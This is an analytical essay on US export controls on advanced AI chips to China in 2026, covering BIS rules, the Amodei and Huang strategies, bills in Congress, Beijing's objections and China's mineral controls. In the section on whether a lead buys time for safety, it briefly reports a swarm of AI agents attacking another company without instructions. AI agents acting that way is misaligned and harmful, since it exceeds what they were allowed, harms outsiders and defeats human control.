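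President Trump's own explanation was about which generation of chips China may have. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, in "two years or three years", because the Americans would "have something else" by then. He called the chips China may already buy "sort of semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His term ends in January 2029, so much of that period falls after he leaves office, and the remark is better evidence of his thinking than of future US policy.

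Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a similar suggestion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI* quotes him calling Blackwell the "crown jewel" and proposing that Nvidia could sell it once it was two to four places down the company's range. After the Shenzhen trip, he said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). He confirmed that the H200 remained the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell to China (International Business Times, *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

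Both men were describing something close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. That approach makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead and earn money from older products. It is hard to defend as a safety policy, because a chip does not become less useful for training a dangerous model when Nvidia releases a better one, and better algorithms make it more useful. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett collected, one Blackwell chip will do the work of nine of today's in two years and 27 in three. Waiting to sell the chip would help only if defences against misuse improved faster than the algorithms.

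### Whether the rules bind American laboratories

The chip rules leave American companies free to train models of any size at home, and the remote-access rule exempts them from the new licence requirement in the five countries that BIS considers risky for diversion. The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, and a poor safety record would not affect it. BIS presumably trusts American owners not to pass the chips on, which makes sense if the concern is diversion to China.

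This alone doesn't show that officials didn't care about safety at home. BIS regulates exports, and a government that wanted to restrain its own laboratories would use other laws. The Biden administration took a step in that direction with its 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. But the order, since revoked, set no caps, so American developers have never faced a domestic limit comparable to the one Washington imposes on Chinese companies.

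### Whether danger or safety practice affects a licence

The chip thresholds are the same whether the buyer wants to train a model on protein structures or on poetry. Only the January 2025 control on model weights applied to particular models, and it used the size of the training run as a proxy for danger. BIS repealed it in November 2026 without adopting another test of what a model can do.

The exemption for recommender systems is a partial exception, but WilmerHale notes that it excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. A Chinese company that wants to train a language model on a large rented cluster therefore needs a licence even if the model is harmless. For the five countries with a diversion risk, BIS will consider national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to National Law Review.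 An official could take a dangerous model into account under "national security", but the criteria don't include an evaluation of the model.

Good security helps a buyer under the January 2026 rule, which requires applicants to describe the Chinese buyer's physical security, and would have helped under the Diffusion Rule. Such measures have some value for safety because nobody can recall stolen model weights, but they do not show whether a model will help with a weapon or escape its developer's control. The laboratory that tests H200 shipments has no role once the chips are running. The rules give a Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly before release no advantage over one that does no testing.

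### Whether the controls are for sale

The Trump administration has taken money in return for loosening the controls, first through a 15% share of H20 revenue and later through a 25% charge on chips bound for China. It evidently considered those chips safe enough to sell. Charging for them doesn't mean it would sell China any chip, since governments also tax and license exports of arms that they would refuse to sell to an enemy.

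Trade concessions have also played a part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales to China was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Four months later, BIS suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) places the decision "in the wake of" trade negotiations with China. The rule was not specific to AI chips, but BIS had justified it as closing a loophole in controls meant to protect national security.

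The most advanced chips have been harder to buy. Tom's Hardware reported that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping left Blackwell out of their trade truce in autumn 2025, and the administration never granted Nvidia's request to sell it. Nor has the US eased the controls in exchange for safety commitments. After the 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in AI's military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. Mint reports that he also said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, so he was not presenting the agreement as a bargain over chips.

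### Mixed motives inside the government

The administration's licensing decisions also fit poorly with a military motive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in November 2026 that, by 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. About 31% of these were for four companies that the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military: Tencent (150,000, including its subsidiaries), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000).

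Companies with military ties also have ordinary customers, and Nvidia says it made only limited shipments under the approvals and has since stopped them. BIS had also approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips requested, and it says the approvals carried significant additional national security requirements. Even so, an agency concerned above all with the Chinese military would have had little reason to approve 272,000 chips for these four companies. The approvals fit better with a policy of selling older chips while keeping the best ones at home.

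The remote-access rule also had a political motive, at least in its timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. BIS released the rule four days later. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because BIS could hardly have written 132 pages in four days and had already promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

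The government was also divided, so attributing a single motive even to one administration is a simplification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the agency's own rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. Days before the announcement, Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for "leakage" of American chips to China.

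### Denying a rival and preventing an unsafe system

The record most strongly supports the view that the controls are about competition. Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and wrote rules to that end, though military reasons carried more weight under Biden and commercial ones under Trump. Misuse was also a real concern. It was part of BIS's reasoning by December 2024, and the Diffusion Rule later turned it into a control on models, but that control never took practical effect.

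Denying a rival a dangerous capability can still make the world safer. If fewer developers can train a model that helps with biological weapons, fewer can misuse it, have it stolen or release it carelessly. Someone who trusts American companies and their government more than Chinese ones will see a further benefit in American developers being the ones who have the capability. An official could sincerely support the controls for these reasons, and some of those who wrote the January 2025 rule probably did.

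Preventing anyone from building an unsafe system would require a rule that applied to the leading developers wherever they were. The companies nearest the frontier are the most likely to meet a new danger first, and most of them are American. Export controls can keep a Chinese company from getting enough chips to train such a system, but they don't stop an American company with ten times as many chips from training one.

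## Two American strategies for staying ahead: withhold the chips or sell them

Most people who shape American chip policy want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China helps or hurts. One camp would withhold every chip good enough for serious AI work. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The other would keep the newest chips at home and sell China older ones. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November 2026, 11 days after resigning.

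Both men have money at stake, because Nvidia earns revenue from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Amodei denies that the controls are a way to avoid competition. Anthropic has also given up some business for its position by refusing to serve any company with a majority owner based in China.

### The case for withholding

Tarun Chhabra (2025), giving Anthropic's view to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* makes the argument most fully. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed.

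On Amodei's account, better algorithms don't reduce the demand for chips. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If someone then finds a way to train twice as efficiently, the 40% model costs only $5 million. Amodei says companies still spend the whole budget, and often more, to train a better model, because a more capable system is worth so much to them.

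He also thought DeepSeek's low costs were unremarkable. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's base model was behind the leading American ones by a further factor of two. It could therefore have cost an eighth as much as a year-old American model without beating the trend. DeepSeek was not short of chips either. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, though Amodei could not confirm this. He guessed that this was between a third and a half of what the major American developers had.

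The argument also depends on China being unable to make enough chips of its own. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He considered Huawei's Ascend chips substantially less capable than Nvidia's and doubted that China could produce enough of them. If he was right, China could reach millions only by buying or smuggling American chips. The controls could work without stopping all smuggling, because smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

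The licences that BIS granted in 2026 indicate how much computing power permitted sales could add. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips. If these were all H200s working together at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than three weeks. That is the size of training run at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. Chinese-linked companies had applied for 3.4 million chips in total, so full approval would have given them the "millions" that Amodei wanted to keep from them.

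In the last step, Amodei argues that if China gets the chips, both countries will have extremely capable AI, and he fears China will put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it doesn't, he expects only the United States and its allies to have such systems, at least for a while. That lead could become lasting if AI helps to build better AI. He says his aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China's people should still benefit from AI in medicine and the economy.

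He put the case more bluntly at Davos in January 2026, when he compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey (2026), *Anthropic CEO*). But Anthropic's own warnings point to a limit of the strategy. In July 2026 the company urged tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one (Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Distillation still takes chips, but it lets a developer get more ability out of the chips it has, and a ban on hardware doesn't stop anyone from copying outputs.

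### The case for selling

In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said that "America must win the global AI competition." He argued that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Selling older chips to China is consistent with both principles.

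The argument for selling the chips depends largely on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with the company's own tools, chiefly its CUDA platform, and would have to rewrite and retune much of their code to use Huawei's chips. Chinese developers have little reason to switch while they can buy from Nvidia. If they can't, they will have to switch, and Huawei will gain many customers who help it find and fix faults. It can then sell the improved product abroad. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar argument in July 2025, when he defended H20 sales as a way to keep Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei has since bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington has scrambled to make a counteroffer.

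Defenders of sales also point to research budgets. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American chip companies fund research from their worldwide revenue, so losing sales in China leaves them with less to spend on it and Huawei with more.

This is probably a weak argument in Nvidia's case. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200s it had licences to sell, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, but it evidently doesn't base its plans on that money. The Dutch toolmaker ASML has more to lose, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

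China's own policy complicates the software argument. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its domestic industry. American sales can't keep developers on Nvidia's software if their government is steering them away from it. But the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that many Chinese companies still want to buy them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, an H200 sold in China would take business from it and add little to the country's total computing power, as Huang's side hopes. If Huawei already sells every chip it can get made, the H200 would not reduce its sales, and China would have one more chip, as Amodei fears. The software argument has some force in either case, because a developer with Nvidia chips will keep writing programs for them. The claim that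 sales deny Huawei a market has force only in the first case, and which case applies may change as Chinese factories expand.

### The dispute between the Treasury and Commerce

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent reportedly asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place.

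Bessent then made the complaint himself on television on 13 November. He said the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

According to Curi and Caputo's sources, Lutnick had resisted because he worried about escalating the trade war with China. Trump gave much the same explanation, telling reporters that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. Trump also said he would not replace Lutnick.

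Fear of Chinese retaliation is a separate reason for leniency from Huang's. China can restrict exports of the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components. An official could want to withhold every advanced chip and still hesitate to provoke Beijing over a single company. Daniel Remler, who ran AI policy in Biden's State Department and now works at the Center for a New American Security, says more generally that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against all their other problems, "from the war in Iran to rare earths".

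Bessent doesn't clearly belong to the withholding camp either. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports that in the same interview he said Trump had made it clear that China should not receive Nvidia chips "above H100s". But BIS had by then approved hundreds of thousands of H200s and comparable chips, and Bessent later endorsed the existing restrictions. His complaint about Megaspeed was that Commerce had failed to act against a suspected diverter.

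Enforcement matters to both strategies. Smuggling undermines a ban on all sales, and it also undermines selling only older chips, because a Chinese company that can get smuggled Blackwell chips has less use for a licensed H200. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

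### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon decide part of the question. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one. The White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centres without endorsing the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

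Under the version of the AI Overwatch Act introduced in the House, chipmakers would still apply to the Commerce Department for export licences, but the department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain exports. Congress could block a licence in that time by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced this version by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

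Congress would probably struggle to block a licence. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and a president whose officials wanted to grant the licence would probably refuse to sign. The notice might matter more, because members of Congress would learn about a large approval before the chips left the country, when public criticism could still change the outcome.

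The bill as prepared for the defence package goes further. Eastland says it aims to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it includes measures against remote access. If it became law in January 2027, the 18 months would end in July 2028, sooner than the two or three years Trump mentioned in Shenzhen. Unless Congress extended it, the ban might therefore change little about when China gets the chips, but the administration could not trade them away in a negotiation until the ban expired.

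Another of the bills, the Match Act, targets China's ability to make its own chips, which is the second step in Amodei's argument. It would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and would direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies after a period of negotiation. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML's engineers could service them with American permission. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips.

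The Gain AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks, was an earlier attempt to combine the two strategies. It would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could offer them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. When Huang told the Senate committee that the best chips should go to American companies first, Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental". Huang said he did not recall the remark. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales similarly bars exports that would delay American orders.

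### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The arguments so far are mostly about power, but some advocates of withholding also say that a lead would give American developers time to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

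He proposes three steps. First, each leading developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic has committed to this alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In his essay, Amodei still asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026) and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", almost the words Jake Sullivan used in 2022. He writes that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb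 China's AI development*, 2026).

A developer's lead limits how much extra time it can take without being overtaken. If American developers are eight months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese developers keep theirs, China catches up after 16 months. The Americans will have made eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months, equal to their original lead. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older. A gap of that size would not provide the year or two he wants. Chip controls could widen the gap by slowing China down, and an agreement with China could remove the need to stay ahead during the slowdown.

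How a country gets its lead also matters, because slowing a rival delays the rival's dangerous systems, while speeding up at home brings the first dangerous system closer. Withholding chips could do some of both, since when chips are scarce, American companies may get the ones that China doesn't.

The larger problem is that a leader has strong reasons to use its lead for something other than slowing down. In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that the United States could use AI to build better AI and so make its advantage last. In 2026 he wrote that this process could outrun people's ability to control it and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The United States cannot use the same months both to race through that process and to hold back from it. American companies also compete with one another, so even with an eight-month national lead over China, the leading company may be only weeks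 ahead of its nearest American rival. That company can't slow down for long on its own without losing its place.

Some form of coordination could solve that problem, but Amodei says parts of it are legally difficult and would need government support. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has rejected the idea of slowing down, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". No American rule currently reserves any of the lead for safety work.

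The argument for a lead still has some merit. A country that is ahead can choose to slow down later, while one that has fallen behind may feel it has no choice. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei listed export controls among the measures that keep such options open, but added that these were "not enough". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also supports the controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but doubts that an aggressively adversarial view of China leads to good results. Bauschard (2026) is more sceptical in *The Race to What?*, finding the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asking why Americans assume they would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries.

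### The premise both camps share

In his opening statement at the December hearing, Scott said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang agreed, but they differed over which sales would help China catch up and whether Nvidia had done enough to stop prohibited sales.

Some supporters of withholding chips do want limits on AI at home. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three chip bills and said the country needs "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". A separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety standards for powerful models. But these would be domestic rules that the United States could repeal at any time. The chip bills don't depend on them, and nobody at the hearing offered them to China in exchange for anything.

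Amodei comes closest to breaking with the premise, because he accepts that pacing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. But in the meantime he wants to keep the chip restrictions and make the American lead as large as possible. Huang would sell China more than Amodei, but he also insists that the United States always have better chips and more of them. Under either strategy, the United States decides how much computing power China may buy and accepts no corresponding limit on its own.

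## Beijing's case against the controls

The Chinese government objects to the controls in principle, whichever American strategy prevails. Each time the United States has tightened the rules, Chinese ministries have accused it in much the same terms of stretching the concept of national security, breaking trade rules and trying to hold back China's development.

### The reply of 17 November 2026

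China's Commerce Ministry objected to the remote-access rule the day after BIS released it. A spokesperson said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security, abused export controls" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The spokesperson added that the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents and disrupted the chip supply chain, and said China wanted to return to consultation but would take countermeasures if the United States persisted.

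Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used harsher language, calling the rule a typical act of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction is the use of one country's law to govern conduct in others. Guo also accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chip*.

Beijing had made most of these arguments before. In June, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules, the Chinese ministry complained of "discriminatory measures" and controls imposed "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). President Xi made the point more generally in Shanghai in July, when he opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security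 above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry has more recently accused Washington of breaking an understanding between the presidents, but it did not say which commitment it meant. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint about China on 6 November, telling Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing had not fully kept the promises on rare earths and farm purchases it made when Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025 (UDN, *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026)).

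Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, is less hopeful about consultation than the ministries. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, he says the Shenzhen summit will not change America's decision to compete strategically with China, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions" about such diplomacy. He doesn't dispute that the controls are unfair. But if he is right about America's decision, reminding Washington of a consensus between the presidents will achieve little.

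### How the charges hold up

On national security, BIS replies that it wants foreign companies to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, as long as nobody uses sensitive computing power to threaten the United States (NDTV Profit). Its older argument is that Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion could put any advanced chip in the Chinese military's hands.

Beijing's charge still has some merit, because US law treats technological leadership as part of national security and BIS has approved chips for companies with ties to the Chinese military. The military concern isn't just a pretext, since China's armed forces want AI, but it doesn't fully explain the policy.

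China took the charge about trade rules to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, two months after the first chip controls. WTO rules generally forbid members to restrict exports through bans or licences, but an exception allows a member to do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to settle questions of national security and that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel had rejected that reading of the exception in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, so China's complaint was at least arguable. But a victory would have been hard to enforce, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after Washington blocked new judges.

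On long-arm jurisdiction, BIS says it is only closing a way around existing restrictions (Infobae, *China califica de "coerción económica" las nuevas restricciones de EEUU* (2026)). That explains why BIS wants to regulate a data centre in Malaysia, but does not by itself establish that it has the right to. The stronger American answer is that China does the same. When Beijing banned some mineral exports to the United States in December 2024, it threatened legal action against anyone "in any country or region" who passed the Chinese minerals on to American buyers (Guangxi News, *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026)). China also cited its own national security to justify that ban.

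American officials have also denied trying to hold back China's development. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called the controls "tailored measures" aimed at a narrow slice of technology and rejected the Chinese description of them as a technology blockade. The controls do leave most trade in chips alone. But Sullivan's call seven months earlier for the largest possible lead, and Gina Raimondo's later account of the strategy, support Beijing's charge in advanced chips and AI, though they don't show a plan to stop China's economy from growing.

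### The alleged back doors in the H20

Beijing has also claimed that the chips Washington allows might be dangerous to their buyers. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip. A back door is a hidden way to control a device or take data from it. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and submit documents, but published no technical evidence.

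Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer said that building in back doors would be a gift to hackers. The company had good commercial reasons to say so, but it also opposed American proposals to put such controls in its chips.

The summons also suited a government that was steering companies towards Chinese chips. No evidence has been published that the H20 had a back door, and without it there is little reason to believe that it did. The worry about future chips is easier to understand. A week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are. The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. If chips carried the digital licences that some researchers propose, a foreign regulator could switch off a Chinese data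 centre by not renewing its licences.

The American reply is that a location check is meant to catch smugglers. It could report roughly where a chip is without reading its data or turning it off. A Chinese buyer would still have to trust an American company's word that the chip did nothing else, unless an inspector both sides accepted could examine the design.

### What Beijing proposes instead

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after BIS tightened the chip thresholds. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for tests and assessments based on a system's level of risk. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, an evident reference to the American controls. It sets no limit on compute and has no provision for countries to inspect one another.

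The second proposal, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out of a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It describes AI as a potential "international public good" and urges countries to build data centres and computing capacity faster, with particular attention to developing countries. It also calls for risk assessments, shared information about threats and ways to trace misuse. These measures might help governments learn about a dangerous system, but the plan would not cap training runs or require any government to open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

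At the same conference, China proposed what is now the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)), but not the United States. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

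Chinese officials described WAICO's tasks in a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Sun and Zhou 2026, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*). Its priority will be helping developing countries build their AI capacity. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects and support the United Nations' work on AI. Officials said it would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any member's AI development. This wording allows for necessary ones, but the officials named none and did not mention a compute limit or inspections.

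All three proposals respond to a complaint about access to technology. A country that believes a rival is denying it technology will naturally ask for open supply chains and a larger say in the rules, and many developing countries want the same things. A limit on compute would instead restrict access, and Beijing might see it as an American restriction under another name, particularly if it froze an existing American lead.

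Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues in a statement urging governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. The signatories recommended these as domestic rules, so they were not asking for American inspectors in China.

Washington has shown little interest in the Chinese proposals. The AI Action Plan directs American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. WAICO, as its founders describe it, would not exercise such control. The objection to Chinese influence applies better to the organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai.

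### Controls on minerals

China's most effective response to the chip controls has been to restrict materials that American industry needs. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times article *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium. These materials are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

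In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on ASML's machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August, whatever the destination. It added some graphite products that December and antimony in September 2024.

On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China's Commerce Ministry issued Announcement No. 46, which targeted only the United States. Its first clause banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, the ministry would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would examine graphite exports more strictly. The policy of refusal resembles the presumption of denial that BIS applies to China. The ministry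 cited national security and non-proliferation, but outside observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls.

In 2025 China turned to rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and other products, whose processing it dominates. In April it put seven of them under export control, mainly in response to the tariffs Trump had announced on most of the world. In October it announced much wider rules that were in effect its own version of the US foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and the ministry would have decided case by case on rare earths for making advanced chips.

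Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan. In November 2025, China suspended the October rules and the second clause of Announcement No. 46 for about a year (GDN Online).

The October rules were due to return on 10 November 2026, but China extended their suspension by two months. The suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November. On 24 November, only ten days after threatening countermeasures over the remote-access rule, China announced that it would extend that suspension too, until 27 January 2027.

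| Chinese control | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Presumed refusal of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
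| Wider rare-earth rules | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

While China's ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States is suspended, American civilian buyers go through ordinary licensing, where they have a much better chance of approval. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has not eliminated its export control system. The extension does not cover heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for weapons (World Journal, *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026)).

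In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy affiliated with China's Commerce Ministry, calls the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Its two-month length also suggests a more calculated motive, because China avoided breaking the truce but could restore the ban soon afterwards if talks failed. The American reply is that the goodwill is incomplete. Bessent's complaint on 6 November was about rare earths, and UDN cites an unnamed think tank's estimate that Chinese exports of them to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan.

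### Retaliation and reciprocal limits

Each country now has a one-sided control on something the other needs. Trade diplomats often call this reciprocity, but under a reciprocal limit on AI, each country would restrict its own development. China's mineral controls instead restrict American buyers, to punish the United States or make it give way.

China's mineral controls also don't measure anything about AI. A gallium shortage may raise the price of a radar or delay a chip, but an American developer that already has its chips can train as large a model as before. The shortage would also affect companies regardless of their safety practices.

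In the Busan truce, the United States and China exchanged access to goods by each suspending measures against the other. If the United States lifted every chip control and China lifted every mineral control, both would have kept their side of a fair bargain, and developers in both countries could build larger systems than they can now.

Retaliation can still restrain a government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported delay over Megaspeed is one example, and concern for the truce gives Beijing a reason not to restore its bans. But this restraint applies to new trade restrictions. China regulates its own developers, for instance by requiring security assessments of public chatbots, and several American states have passed AI laws. Neither country adopted these rules in exchange for limits on the other, and neither has offered to cap its largest training runs if the other does the same.

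## The case for limits that bind both sides

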